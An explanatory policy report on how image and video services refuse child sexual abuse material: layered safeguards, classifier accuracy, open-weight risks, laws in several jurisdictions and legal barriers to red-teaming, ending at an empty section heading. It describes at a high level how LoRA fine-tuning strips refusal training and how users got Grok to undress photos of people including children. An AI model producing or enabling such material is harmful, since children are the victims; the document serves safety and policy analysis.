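# Child safety refusal policies for generative image and video models: what they require and how compliance is tested

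## How image and video services refuse requests involving minors

Generative image and video models create pictures or clips from written requests, sometimes combined with an uploaded photograph. Companies that offer these models as online services generally promise that the models will not produce sexual content depicting anyone under 18, and governments increasingly require this. The most direct test is to request such content, but in most countries the tester commits a crime if the model produces it, usually even if the tester meant well.

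For most other kinds of harmful output, developers rely on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system break its rules to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes red teaming with child sexual abuse material as illegal in the United States, "even simulated". Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that developers either test a lawful concept as a proxy for the unlawful one or avoid such testing altogether. Most of the evidence on whether these refusals work is therefore indirect, and it is hard to interpret without some idea of how the service processes a request.

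Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video showing the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a person under 18. Investigators prefer the term to "child pornography", which implies consent, according to *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) from Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit that makes the detection software Safer. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with a generative model. The child may be invented, a real child whose ordinary photograph was altered, or a known victim of past abuse whose likeness appears in new images. Nudification is the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. If that person is a minor, the result is AI-generated CSAM, even if the original photograph was innocent.

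### One request, start to finish

Suppose a mother uploads a photograph of her family on a beach to an image service and asks it to turn the grey sky blue. The service is hosted, meaning the model runs on the company's computers and she uses it through an app or website. Her request is subject to the service's safety stack, which is all the layers that together prevent prohibited output. The lowest layer is applied before the model is trained, when developers filter the training images. OpenAI removes CSAM from its training data and reports confirmed finds to the authorities. It hopes this will keep the model from learning to produce such material at all.

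A user's request goes through a check before anything reaches the image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a technical document that accompanies a release, describes a language model that compares the request with the company's policies and refuses it if it violates them. Some services also keep lists of blocked words.

The photograph needs its own checks. The oldest is hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint of the file and compares it with the fingerprints of images that experts have confirmed as CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends that other companies use a kind of fingerprint that still matches after someone has resized or compressed the file. But hash matching finds only known images, and Safer by Thorn points out that a newly generated image is almost never one of them. Services therefore add a classifier, a model that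 estimates how likely an uncatalogued image is to be CSAM. Runway, which specialises in video, describes the same combination in *Our Approach to Child Safety*.

The beach photograph passes both. It could still be used for abuse, since nudification starts from this sort of picture, and a filter that checks only the photograph would find nothing wrong with it. Detecting the abuse depends on checking the photograph together with the instruction. OpenAI lists a combined analysis of the uploaded image and prompt among the layers for Images 2.5, intended to catch malicious edits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does not list this analysis for the preceding version, although a monitor in that version already examined both text and image inputs.

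Then the model generates the picture, and a monitor inspects the result before the mother sees it. Video takes more work at this stage. For the first version of its video generator, OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes classifiers that scanned two frames per second, or forty for the longest clip then on offer, and withheld the video if they judged it unsafe. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) adds transcripts of the soundtrack and written descriptions of the scene to the material under inspection. (OpenAI closed Sora in April 2026, but its cards remain among the more detailed public descriptions of how a video service handles minors.)

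A request can be refused or blocked, and the difference matters when measuring compliance. A refusal is the system's decision, made before it generates anything, not to carry out the request. A block stops an input or a finished output because a classifier or monitor judges that it breaks policy. The user gets no picture in either case, but a block on a finished image means that the model made the prohibited picture and that it existed briefly on the company's servers. That is tolerable when testing for gore, for example, but the law forbids testers to create CSAM deliberately.

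Some models rewrite a risky request into a safe one and draw that instead of refusing, which OpenAI calls a "safe completion". In tests with hostile prompts across all its policy areas, the Images 2.0 mode trained to do this produced violating images 6.7% of the time before any blocking, compared with 22% for the standard mode. Safe completions complicate outside testing because the user still receives a picture, so a tester who only counts refusals will score them as failures.

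### After the image: accounts and reports

The last layer is action against the user. When a classifier flags possible abuse, OpenAI sends the case to trained human reviewers. The company bans anyone who attempts to upload or generate CSAM and reports them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US nonprofit that receives such reports from technology companies. Runway also threatens a permanent ban and, "where appropriate", a report.

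In November 2026 OpenAI added a step before account closure, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). A user who tries to find abusive material in ChatGPT now gets a warning and a pointer to specialist help, loses the conversation, and cannot use the service for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer suspensions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities. This is milder than the immediate ban of 2025. The new rule may cover looking for material and the 2025 rule uploading or making it, but the line between them is not obvious.

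Many people use a hosted model through another business's app, so the developer may see only a stream of requests from one corporate customer, without knowing which user sent each one. OpenAI asks these businesses to attach a stable, anonymised identifier for each user to their requests, so that it can trace misuse to one person without cutting off the whole company. It also recommends that they run their own layered detection, have people review serious flags, and register to report to NCMEC. OpenAI also scans business customers' traffic for CSAM, but exempts customers who "meet strict criteria for removal". ChatGPT's safeguards therefore do not necessarily apply to every product that uses the same model.

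### Two judgments, both uncertain

A rule against sexual content depicting minors requires two judgments about a picture, whereas a rule against gore requires only one. The service must decide both whether the person appears to be under 18 and whether the content is sexual, because many pictures of children are innocent and sexual images of adults fall under other rules.

Age is hard to judge partly because a generated person has no actual age. A service can go only by the person's appearance and the wording of the request, and people don't look visibly different once they turn eighteen. Even in photographs of real people, many faces could be sixteen or twenty-two.

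The most informative public figures come from OpenAI's tests of the classifier it built for Sora to predict whether an image showed someone under 18. The company tested it on 4,974 images of adults and children, some realistic and some "fictitious" (animated, cartoon or sketched). The classifier was meant to flag only realistic children. It flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children and wrongly flagged 36 of 1,370 realistic adults. It did much worse on fictitious children, wrongly flagging 323 of 1,050.

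These counts also illustrate how safeguards are scored. If each "realistic child" image is treated as a violating item, recall, the share of violating items that the safeguard catches, is 98% (1,555 of 1,589). Precision, the share of flagged items that violate the policy, is 81% (1,555 of 1,921). Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a legitimate request.

The classifier's precision depends heavily on the share of images that show children. Almost a third of OpenAI's test images showed realistic children. If only 100 of 10,000 realistic photographs showed a child, a classifier with the same error rates would find about 98 of the children and wrongly flag about 260 adults, so nearly three in four flags would be mistakes. The card also gives no breakdown by age. A classifier can do very well on images of eight-year-olds and still be poor at identifying seventeen-year-olds as minors, and many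 of the disputed cases would be around that age.

The errors also vary by race. OpenAI acknowledges research in which age-prediction models systematically underestimate the age of people from certain racial groups, which would wrongly block more adults from those groups. Classifiers can also miss abuse images at uneven rates, which leaves children unprotected. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that a newer OpenAI classifier for CSAM caught about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 85 to 90% for the other groups. Nobody has yet established whether age estimation contributes to that gap.

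The second judgment, whether content is sexual, depends on context that an image conveys poorly. The beach photograph clearly shows children and a lot of bare skin, but it is not sexual. A medical illustration of a child's anatomy may show full nudity and still be legitimate, and Kale and colleagues cite children's medical imagery as a case where a model cannot easily separate the harmful concept from the useful one. For a drawn character of unclear age, the difficulty is again with the first judgment, because many drawing styles give adults large eyes and small bodies, and the character may have no recorded age. OpenAI's policy for Sora allowed drawn children in non-sexual scenes, but the 323 wrongly flagged drawings show that the classifier was far from able to apply that policy.

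A service can avoid judging nudity and age separately by using a classifier trained directly on confirmed CSAM, which a few organisations can build under strict controls. In *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) compare this method with combining a nudity detector and an age estimator. The combined detectors miss abuse images in which the child's face is out of view or there is no explicit nudity. A classifier trained on real material can catch more of these images, but the combined detectors can be built without holding illegal images. François and colleagues complain that a company buying such a tool often cannot find out which method was used.

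A service can respond to this uncertainty with a cruder rule that avoids fine judgments. At its launch in December 2024, Sora rejected every request to animate a photograph containing someone under 18, so it would have refused the mother's picture however innocent her purpose. By March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) said users could make videos from photographs of family and friends if they confirmed that the people shown had consented, with stricter limits on images of "kids and young-looking persons". A rule for people who look young will also catch some adults, and OpenAI evidently preferred that to missing some minors.

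### When the model leaves the building

The company ran all the checks on the mother's request on computers it controls. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run elsewhere, nearly all of those checks are optional. The developer can include a filter with the download, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. The developer also has no account to suspend and doesn't receive the requests, so it can't report them.

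Developers can also train the model itself to refuse. Kale and colleagues cite research showing that further training easily reverses this. One common, inexpensive form of further training is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which produces a small add-on file that specialises an existing model. Offenders have used it to adapt models on CSAM. According to Kale and colleagues, most AI-generated abuse imagery, and most models tuned to produce it, derive from open-source models.

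That leaves the developer with measures it can take before release, mainly cleaning the training data. Removing every abuse image would not be enough, because a model can combine what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography into a new image, which is known as concept fusion. After release, the websites that host models for download can remove those that violate their rules. Kale and colleagues describe this as mostly reactive, with platforms removing models after someone flags them instead of assessing them before publication.

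A company that runs its own model can choose to refuse prohibited requests, measure how often it fails to do so, and fix the problem for all its users at once. The developer of an open-weight model can test only the version it releases, and the results may no longer hold for a copy that someone else has modified. Hosting a model does not guarantee that it will refuse, however. Nudification apps are often hosted services too, and many of their operators have tuned an open-weight model to do what a mainstream service would refuse.

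## What the law prohibits and demands of developers

A company that hosts its own model can refuse prohibited requests, but the law does not always require it to. Its obligations depend largely on whether a rule covers the image itself, the tool built to make it, or the service that hosts images and tools for other people. There are separate duties to assess risks and report abuse.

Image offences apply to whoever makes, keeps or shares the picture, so they fall mainly on users. Tool offences apply to anyone who builds or passes on a generator for abuse, whether a company or one person with an adapted copy of someone else's model. Hosting rules and the duties to assess and report apply to companies.

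Countries differ most in how they regulate the tools that can generate CSAM. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) compares the law of England and Wales with that of the United States. Both criminalise creating and distributing AI-generated CSAM, but US federal law does not criminalise making a tool to generate it, while the UK Parliament passed such an offence in 2026. In the European Union and Australia, the rules depend on whether a generator has adequate safeguards.

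### The image

Sexual imagery of invented children is harder to prohibit under American law than under English law, because the US Constitution protects speech. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic imagery is protected unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. The Court reasoned in part that making such imagery harms no child. That reasoning applies better to a drawing than to the output of a model whose training data included photographs of real abuse.

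Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which, according to Mai and colleagues, limited the ban on synthetic CSAM to obscene depictions. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), a picture is obscene only if it meets three conditions: an average person, applying current community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy sexual) interest; it is patently offensive; and it has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

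A classifier can't apply the obscenity test as a jury can, because community standards and artistic value aren't visible in an image's pixels. A company can avoid this problem by refusing all sexual content depicting minors, whether or not it is obscene, which makes its rule broader than the criminal law.

Mai and colleagues list three cases in which federal law on possession covers an AI-generated image: it depicts an identifiable real child, it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child, or it is obscene. The second case seems to conflict with the Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft*, because a photorealistic picture of a child who does not exist, and which a jury would not find obscene, seems to be both covered by the statute and protected by that decision.

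England and Wales have no equivalent obstacle. Section 1 of the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, and the latter includes photorealistic AI output. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers cartoons, drawings and other unrealistic images, which it calls "prohibited images", and sets a different threshold for their content. The style of a picture therefore determines which law applies, and a drawing may be lawful where a realistic version of the same scene would be indecent.

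Under these image offences, a user who deliberately obtains an illegal picture breaks the law whatever safeguards the service has. A tester who does so may also break the law, because US federal law has no exemption for testing and the UK has passed one that is not yet in force.

### Tools made for abuse

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends UK criminal law from CSA images to the tools used to generate them. For England and Wales, section 72 amends the Sexual Offences Act 2003 to make it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" CSA images or for "facilitating the creation of" them, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

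The definitions are broad. "CSA images" include prohibited images as well as photographs and pseudo-photographs, so a generator that produces only drawings can be covered. Scotland's version of the offence leaves out prohibited images. A "thing" includes a program, a service or information in electronic form, so it can cover both a nudification website and a single LoRA file.

The Act has received Royal Assent, but in late August 2026 the official text still marked the offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

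The phrase "for use for" separates a tool made for abuse from one merely capable of it. Mai and colleagues read the offence as covering programs and services that someone produced with the intention of creating CSAM, not those that merely could create it. A mainstream image generator may be able to produce CSAM through concept fusion, but on that reading its developer commits no offence if they never intended this, however weak the filters are. A person who trains a LoRA on abuse images to make more of them clearly commits the offence.

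The Act's wording does not settle whether a nudification app is made "for use for" creating CSA images. The maker may say that the app is for pictures of adults, but it works just as well on a photograph of a fifteen-year-old. The Act also creates an offence covering generators of non-consensual intimate images of adults, so prosecutors may have another way to charge the maker.

Proof is also a problem. Mai and colleagues consider it an open technical question how to determine whether a model specialises in abuse imagery. A court could look at the training images, the description that came with the file, or how the maker advertised the model, but someone who passes on only the file may leave none of this evidence.

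Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a supplier can commit the offence without intending to produce anything. A person who passes on a tool that somebody else adapted for abuse also commits it, unless they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the tool was. A person who was sent the tool without asking for it has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The maker cannot use either defence. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty.

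The Act does specify "intention" in a separate offence of online facilitation, which covers people who provide, maintain or moderate an internet service to facilitate child sexual exploitation and abuse. This offence was also not yet in force in August 2026, and it carries a sentence of up to ten years. Another provision amends the ban on possessing "paedophile manuals" so that it expressly covers advice on creating CSA images. Mai and colleagues found no equivalent ban in US federal or state law.

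Existing image law might already cover some models. Official guidance in both countries treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, so offenders can't escape liability by keeping pictures in a compressed archive. If a model's parameters counted as such data, possessing the model could amount to possessing CSAM. Mai and colleagues think the principle does not carry over so simply. A compressed archive corresponds exactly to the pictures someone put into it, whereas a model's parameters encode a learned function. A court that accepted the analogy would in effect criminalise the capability to generate CSAM, and it would be unclear which powerful image generators people could lawfully possess.

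Some US states have partly filled the gap in federal law, using different tests for liability. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. This is very narrow because it does not cover developers who have any other genuine purpose. Tennessee's HB 0769 prohibits producing, distributing or knowingly possessing tools and services designed to create CSAM. It is wider than the Texas law, but a prosecutor must still show that the tool was designed for that purpose.

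Minnesota's HF 1606 prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, software or another service from letting users nudify an image of an identifiable person, doing it for them, or advertising either capability. The law covers both adults and minors. It exempts services that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user, which presumably protects conventional photo editors. Because the law applies to what a service does, a general-purpose app that complies with a nudification request is in much the same position as a website built only for nudification.

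The Minnesota rule does not cover sexual images of an invented child, because they show no identifiable person. It is also unclear whether a company "allows" content that it tried to block but its filter missed. Mai and colleagues mention no exception for reasonable efforts.

The European Union is also preparing a criminal rule based on an AI system's purpose. In June 2026, its legislators provisionally agreed to revise their 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines that take reports of such material. The revised directive would cover AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce CSAM. It still needs formal adoption, after which each member state must write it into national law.

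### Hosting, removal and reporting

Many people find abuse images, or the tools to make them, through companies that made neither. The UK image-generator offence exempts an internet company that stores a user's file without knowing what it is, provided the company removes the file promptly on finding out. A website that hosts models can therefore protect itself by acting quickly on reports, and has little reason under this offence to inspect models before publishing them. This is close to the practice that Kale and colleagues describe as mostly reactive.

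The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what others have posted. These services must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and reasonable steps to take it down once they know about it. CSAM offences are among the Act's priority offences, which carry its strictest duties. Ofcom, the regulator, includes links to CSAM as well as the files themselves.

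An image generator fits this scheme awkwardly. If it is built into a social network, its output can spread to other users, and the duties apply to what they see. If a stand-alone generator shows a picture only to the person who requested it, there is no obvious other user to protect. Ofcom is also updating its codes to recommend hash matching for illegal intimate images, according to Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery*. Ofcom expected the change to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved. Hash matching finds only known pictures, so the change would not stop a generator from making new ones.

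American law gives platforms two main duties. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, a platform that becomes aware of CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's reporting system. The platform must also preserve the report, and the REPORT Act of May 2024 extended the required period to one year. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) describes research that found police had struggled to pursue cases under the earlier, shorter period.

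The reporting duty begins when a company becomes aware of abuse, which makes compliance harder to judge. A company that rarely looks for abuse has less to report than one with good classifiers, and may therefore appear cleaner.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this requirement. The Act also makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery, including imagery of children, but only if the person shown is identifiable. The offence therefore covers a nudified photograph of a real pupil circulated by classmates, but not an image of an invented child. It doesn't cover creating the imagery, so it has no direct bearing on whether a generator should have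 refused a request.

A temporary EU framework allows companies to voluntarily detect, report and remove CSAM until 3 April 2028. INHOPE notes that legislators are still negotiating a permanent regulation on online services' responsibilities to assess risks and to detect, report and remove such material.

### Rules that depend on safeguards

The EU has acted faster on the generators themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, and they have applied since 2 December 2026. The first covers systems that make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The second covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM, as defined in the 2011 directive. The CSAM ban applies regardless of consent and, according to the preamble, includes wholly synthetic material.

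A provider, broadly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can break the ban in two ways. The first is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate such material. The second is to offer a system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification. The second applies even if the provider did not intend that outcome, so the ban can cover a mainstream generator as well as a nudification app.

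A provider can lawfully sell a model that could produce CSAM if its safeguards reliably prevent that. The preamble says that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and INHOPE stresses that the rules are not a blanket ban on image generators. The word "reproducible" also suggests that a single result nobody can obtain again would not bring a system under the ban.

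The preamble gives examples of suitable safeguards, and they match the layers that large hosted services already describe:

- cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse
- safe prompt design, and checks on prompts while the service is running
- classifiers, filters and other controls on output
- usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and a procedure for acting on notices

A provider need not use every item. The safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, taking into account foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable attempts to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. If the provider learns that people are bypassing them, it must take corrective measures. If it keeps control of its system through a website or platform, these measures could include tracking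 and reporting misuse.

The binding article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. Under the preamble, which helps to interpret the article but does not override it, a sufficient reduction in the material's likelihood would be enough. Neither sets a maximum failure rate. A generator that failed once in a million hostile attempts would presumably comply and one that failed once in ten would not, but it is unclear where the limit lies between those rates. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how to apply the bans, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

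For open-weight models, it is also unclear what counts as "significant technical modification". Switching off a bundled filter probably doesn't. Adding a LoRA is a harder case, because it changes what the model produces. If regulators treat a LoRA as a minor modification, the developer of an open-weight model may have to answer for what almost any user can add to it, but if they treat it as significant, the ban will not cover one of the main ways in which offenders adapt these models. The new article does not specify which reading is right. The preamble adds only that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way the provider released the system, for example as open source.

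The ban is narrower for "deployers", who use a system rather than provide it. They break it only by using the system for the purpose of generating or manipulating the prohibited material, not by generating it accidentally or by lawfully using a system whose provider neglected its safeguards. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so private users fall mainly under national criminal law.

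National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court. The Commission started with distribution. On the day the ban took effect, it used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services.

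Australia had already made safeguards part of a legal definition. In June 2024, its online safety regulator, eSafety, registered an industry standard for "designated internet services", which include websites, apps and file storage. The standard took effect on 22 December 2024. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued eSafety Commissioner regulatory guidance for compliance with Online Safety Industry Standard*, it requires services, including some that deploy or distribute generative models, to implement measures to eliminate child sexual abuse and pro-terror material.

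eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024) defines a "high impact generative AI" service, one category in the standard, as one that lets people generate material with a machine learning model and lacks sufficient controls to reduce the risk of "synthetic high impact material". That means material in the Australian classifications X18+, for sexually explicit films, or RC ("refused classification"), which includes child sexual abuse material. The category can include pornography generators and also nudification apps without effective controls to prevent their use on children.

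A mainstream generator can therefore stay out of the category by having effective controls. eSafety's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) records that the regulator amended the definition to clarify the position of services whose controls make such output unlikely. A generator of lawful adult pornography will find it hard to avoid the category because its purpose is to produce explicit material.

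eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) also gives the Commissioner power to require documents about risk assessments, so the regulator does not have to rely on a company's assurances. It includes a provision on notifying changes to a service's features that concern the generation of high impact material. A service that loosened its filters could therefore come to the regulator's attention before anyone complained about a particular picture. The standard puts websites that let users upload and share models in a separate category, "model distribution platform".

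### An unfiltered generator under each rule

Suppose a company launches a general-purpose image service in all these places with no filters. The company does not want its model to produce CSAM, but the model will do so, and will also undress people in photographs. No user has yet misused the service.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Has the company broken it? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal image offences | People who make, possess or distribute the images | No |
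| Texas | Developers and distributors of AI systems | No, because CSAM is not the system's sole purpose |
| Tennessee | People who produce, distribute or possess tools | No, because the company did not design the tool for CSAM |
| Minnesota | Owners and controllers of websites, software and services | Probably, if users can nudify identifiable people without special skill |
| UK image-generator offence, once in force | Makers, suppliers and possessors of tools | Probably not, because it did not make the tool for CSAM |
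| UK Online Safety Act | Search and user-to-user services | Only if the Act covers the service and it lacks proportionate measures to protect users |
| US reporting and removal duties | Platforms | No, because it has had no knowledge of CSAM and no removal request |
| EU AI Act | Providers of AI systems | Yes, if users could foreseeably and repeatedly obtain such material |
| Australian industry standard | Designated internet services | It falls into the "high impact" category and has to meet the duties for it |

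Of the rules in the table, only the EU's clearly makes a general-purpose developer liable for lacking working protection against all kinds of CSAM. Minnesota's is stricter in some ways but covers only nudification. The image offences punish misuse, and the Texas and Tennessee laws and the UK's image-generator offence punish people who make or spread tools for it. A company with an innocent purpose can comply with all of these offences and tool laws even if it is careless.

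Even the EU's AI Act does not require the model itself to refuse requests. Refusal training is only one of the examples in the Act's preamble. A service whose model complied with every request could in principle satisfy the Act by reliably blocking the finished images, although compliance would then depend entirely on the classifier.

Suppose the company adds safeguards, but one determined user still obtains an illegal picture. The user has probably committed a crime. The company's position under the AI Act depends on whether others can reproduce the result, whether its safeguards match the state of the art, and whether it fixes the weakness once it learns of it. To defend itself, the company would need evidence of how often its safeguards fail.

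## Who may lawfully test a model

If an engineer tests a company's model with a thousand requests for prohibited images and fifty succeed, the company learns that its safeguards fail on 5% of these requests, but the engineer has also made fifty illegal images. The law prohibits making and possessing such images, and in most places wanting to make the model safer is not a defence.

In an interview for *The Policy Implications of Grok's 'Mass Digital Undressing Spree'* (Hendrix, 2026), Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, points out that prompting a model for child sexual abuse material technically means requesting its production. A tester could therefore face legal risk even if the model refuses every time, because a prosecutor might treat an unsuccessful request as an attempt.

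The company faces legal risk along with its engineer. American online services usually rely on Section 230, a law that shields them from liability for what other people post, but it gives them no immunity from federal criminal law.

### Access, training and generation

Kale and colleagues sort the people who might test a model into four groups, based mainly on US law. "Providers" here means platforms that host AI tools.

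| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

The exceptions for developers concern detection. In certain cases, a company may extract embeddings (numerical summaries of an image) from CSAM it finds on its own platform and use them to train a detector. It needs a partnership with a hotline or the police to work with the images themselves. Hotlines such as NCMEC hold CSAM legally and can give other organisations limited, secure access to build detection tools, but they cannot test whether a generator produces CSAM.

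That leaves the police, who according to Kale and colleagues may lack the money or the technical expertise to assess models. The developers have the expertise and the models but aren't permitted to do the testing. An official with the right security clearance can read classified documents, but no equivalent clearance gives an AI engineer access to CSAM.

The restrictions also slow down people who never intend to generate anything. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that when one of its detection models performs badly, his team has to wait for feedback from partners who are authorised to hold the images. He said Thorn would do more red teaming itself if it could tell which parts were legally risky. Thorn urges AI companies to red-team for CSAM, so its hesitation suggests that the legal uncertainty is real.

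Even protective tools are hard to test. Some researchers make invisible changes to photographs to stop AI editors from manipulating them. To find out whether this protects a child's photograph from nudification, someone has to try to nudify it. Similarly, one way to find out whether a model was trained on CSAM is to make it reproduce its training images, but current techniques rely on prompts that Kale and colleagues consider illegal under US law.

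### The American case for a safe harbour

OpenAI's view that even simulated testing is illegal goes slightly further than settled law, since a tester might in theory produce a wholly synthetic picture that the Constitution protects. But testers can't know which kind of picture they will get until the model generates it. Pfefferkorn told Hendrix that she had seen the Justice Department use the obscenity-based statute in at least half a dozen cases over AI imagery of invented children. Where the picture shows a real, identifiable child, the appeals courts that have considered the question have mostly found no constitutional protection. A company lawyer would be right to advise against relying on the possible protection for synthetic pictures.

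Developers therefore test lawful proxies or do not test in this area at all. In *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, an industry body for child safety, suggests checking before release whether a system can generate, transform, describe or facilitate harmful content, or fails to block it, and repeating the tests when the model or product changes materially. It also acknowledges legal limits on what testers may generate directly. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but did not explain how.

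Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a safe harbour, a law that protects people who test models in good faith. Part of her evidence is a 2025 study in which she and colleagues found widespread fear of prosecution among companies and individual employees. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the study drew on 52 interviews, but these included teachers, police, legislators and victims, so only some of the interviewees could speak about testing models. The study is evidence that fear discourages testing. It does not measure how likely prosecution is, although even a low risk may deter an employee who could go to prison.

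Pfefferkorn (2026) made the argument in the New York Times that January, in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had used it to undress people in photographs, including children. Newser, a news digest, quotes Pfefferkorn's call for immediate hearings in Congress. *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* (Landers, Cuevas and Craig) reports a television interview that week in which she explained that US law has no exception or defence for research or testing. She also doubted that her solution was as easy as the newspaper's headline suggested.

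In 2022 the Justice Department set a precedent in computer security by adopting a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Before that, researchers had reason to keep quiet about vulnerabilities they found. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that the department could issue a similar "comfort letter" for red teaming, or the president could sign an executive order. A later administration can withdraw either one, as Donald Trump did with Joe Biden's orders on AI within days of taking office. A company could also negotiate its own agreement with the department, but that would not protect other companies.

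A statute would last longer than a promise from federal prosecutors. Pfefferkorn recommends a short bill like the REPORT Act, which passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House on a voice vote. To protect testers everywhere, the new law would also have to address state offences, since a federal promise does not bind state prosecutors.

Pfefferkorn has heard the objection on Capitol Hill that a safe harbour would help large technology companies, which some people there would rather punish. She replies that tens of millions of people use these companies' models every day, and the public benefits if the models are as safe as possible. This is a good reply to that objection, and a narrow law could protect testing while leaving a company fully liable for what its released model does.

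The objection is stronger when applied to who would qualify for immunity. An offender could pose as a safety tester, and Pfefferkorn suggests preventing this by limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. That would exclude most impostors, but it would also exclude any university team or charity the company had not hired, so outsiders trying to check the company's claims would be no better off. The company would choose who examined its model and could probably use the contract to control what they published.

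A safe harbour also wouldn't help much where a company already knows about a problem and does little about it. xAI did not need red-teaming to learn that users would try to generate CSAM. Pfefferkorn mentioned to Hendrix a press report based on interviews with about a dozen xAI workers, who had seen many user requests for AI-generated CSAM months before the Grok scandal.

Testers still had no federal exemption in November 2026, when Mai and colleagues reviewed the law. The Senate had passed the *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 20 May 2026, and the House received it the next day. The bill limits the liability of companies that store CSAM for law enforcement agencies. It shows that senators will accept narrow protection for handling this material, but its stated purpose is unrelated to testing generators.

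### Arkansas

At least one state has gone further and exempted some testing from its CSAM offences. Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1877* (2025), which became law as Act 977 on 22 April 2025, extended those offences to AI-generated images that an ordinary person would take for a real child. It exempted images generated during "adversarial testing" if the testing is done in good faith to prevent, detect or reduce the risk of AI systems producing such material.

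The exemption has several limits:

- It covers an "interactive computer service", a term borrowed from Section 230. A company that hosts a generator probably qualifies, but a developer that only publishes a model for download might not.
- Testing must take place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with an AI developer, which rules out testing a service without its developer's cooperation.
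- It excludes anyone who tests for personal or exploitative purposes, or for purposes unrelated to legitimate AI safety testing.

Nobody has to approve the tester in advance. The Act has no register, no inspection and no rule on storing or deleting the images, so a court would have to decide afterwards whether a test was in good faith. The exemption presumably extends to employees acting for the service, although the Act names only the service. Employees might want this confirmed in writing, since they could face prison if the exemption doesn't cover them.

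Mai and colleagues list no testing exemption in any US state, which seems inconsistent with the Arkansas Act. They may have been looking for a scheme that approves particular organisations, as the British one does, which Arkansas lacks. The disagreement matters little in practice because, as Mithani points out, a state exemption gives no protection from federal law. Mithani refers to "some states, like Arkansas" but doesn't name another.

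OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to enable a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor" and to clarify liability for attempts. If a state makes it easier to prosecute someone for a request that produced nothing, testers need an exemption even when the model refuses. The federal offences would remain in place even if every state adopted an exemption.

### The British testing defence

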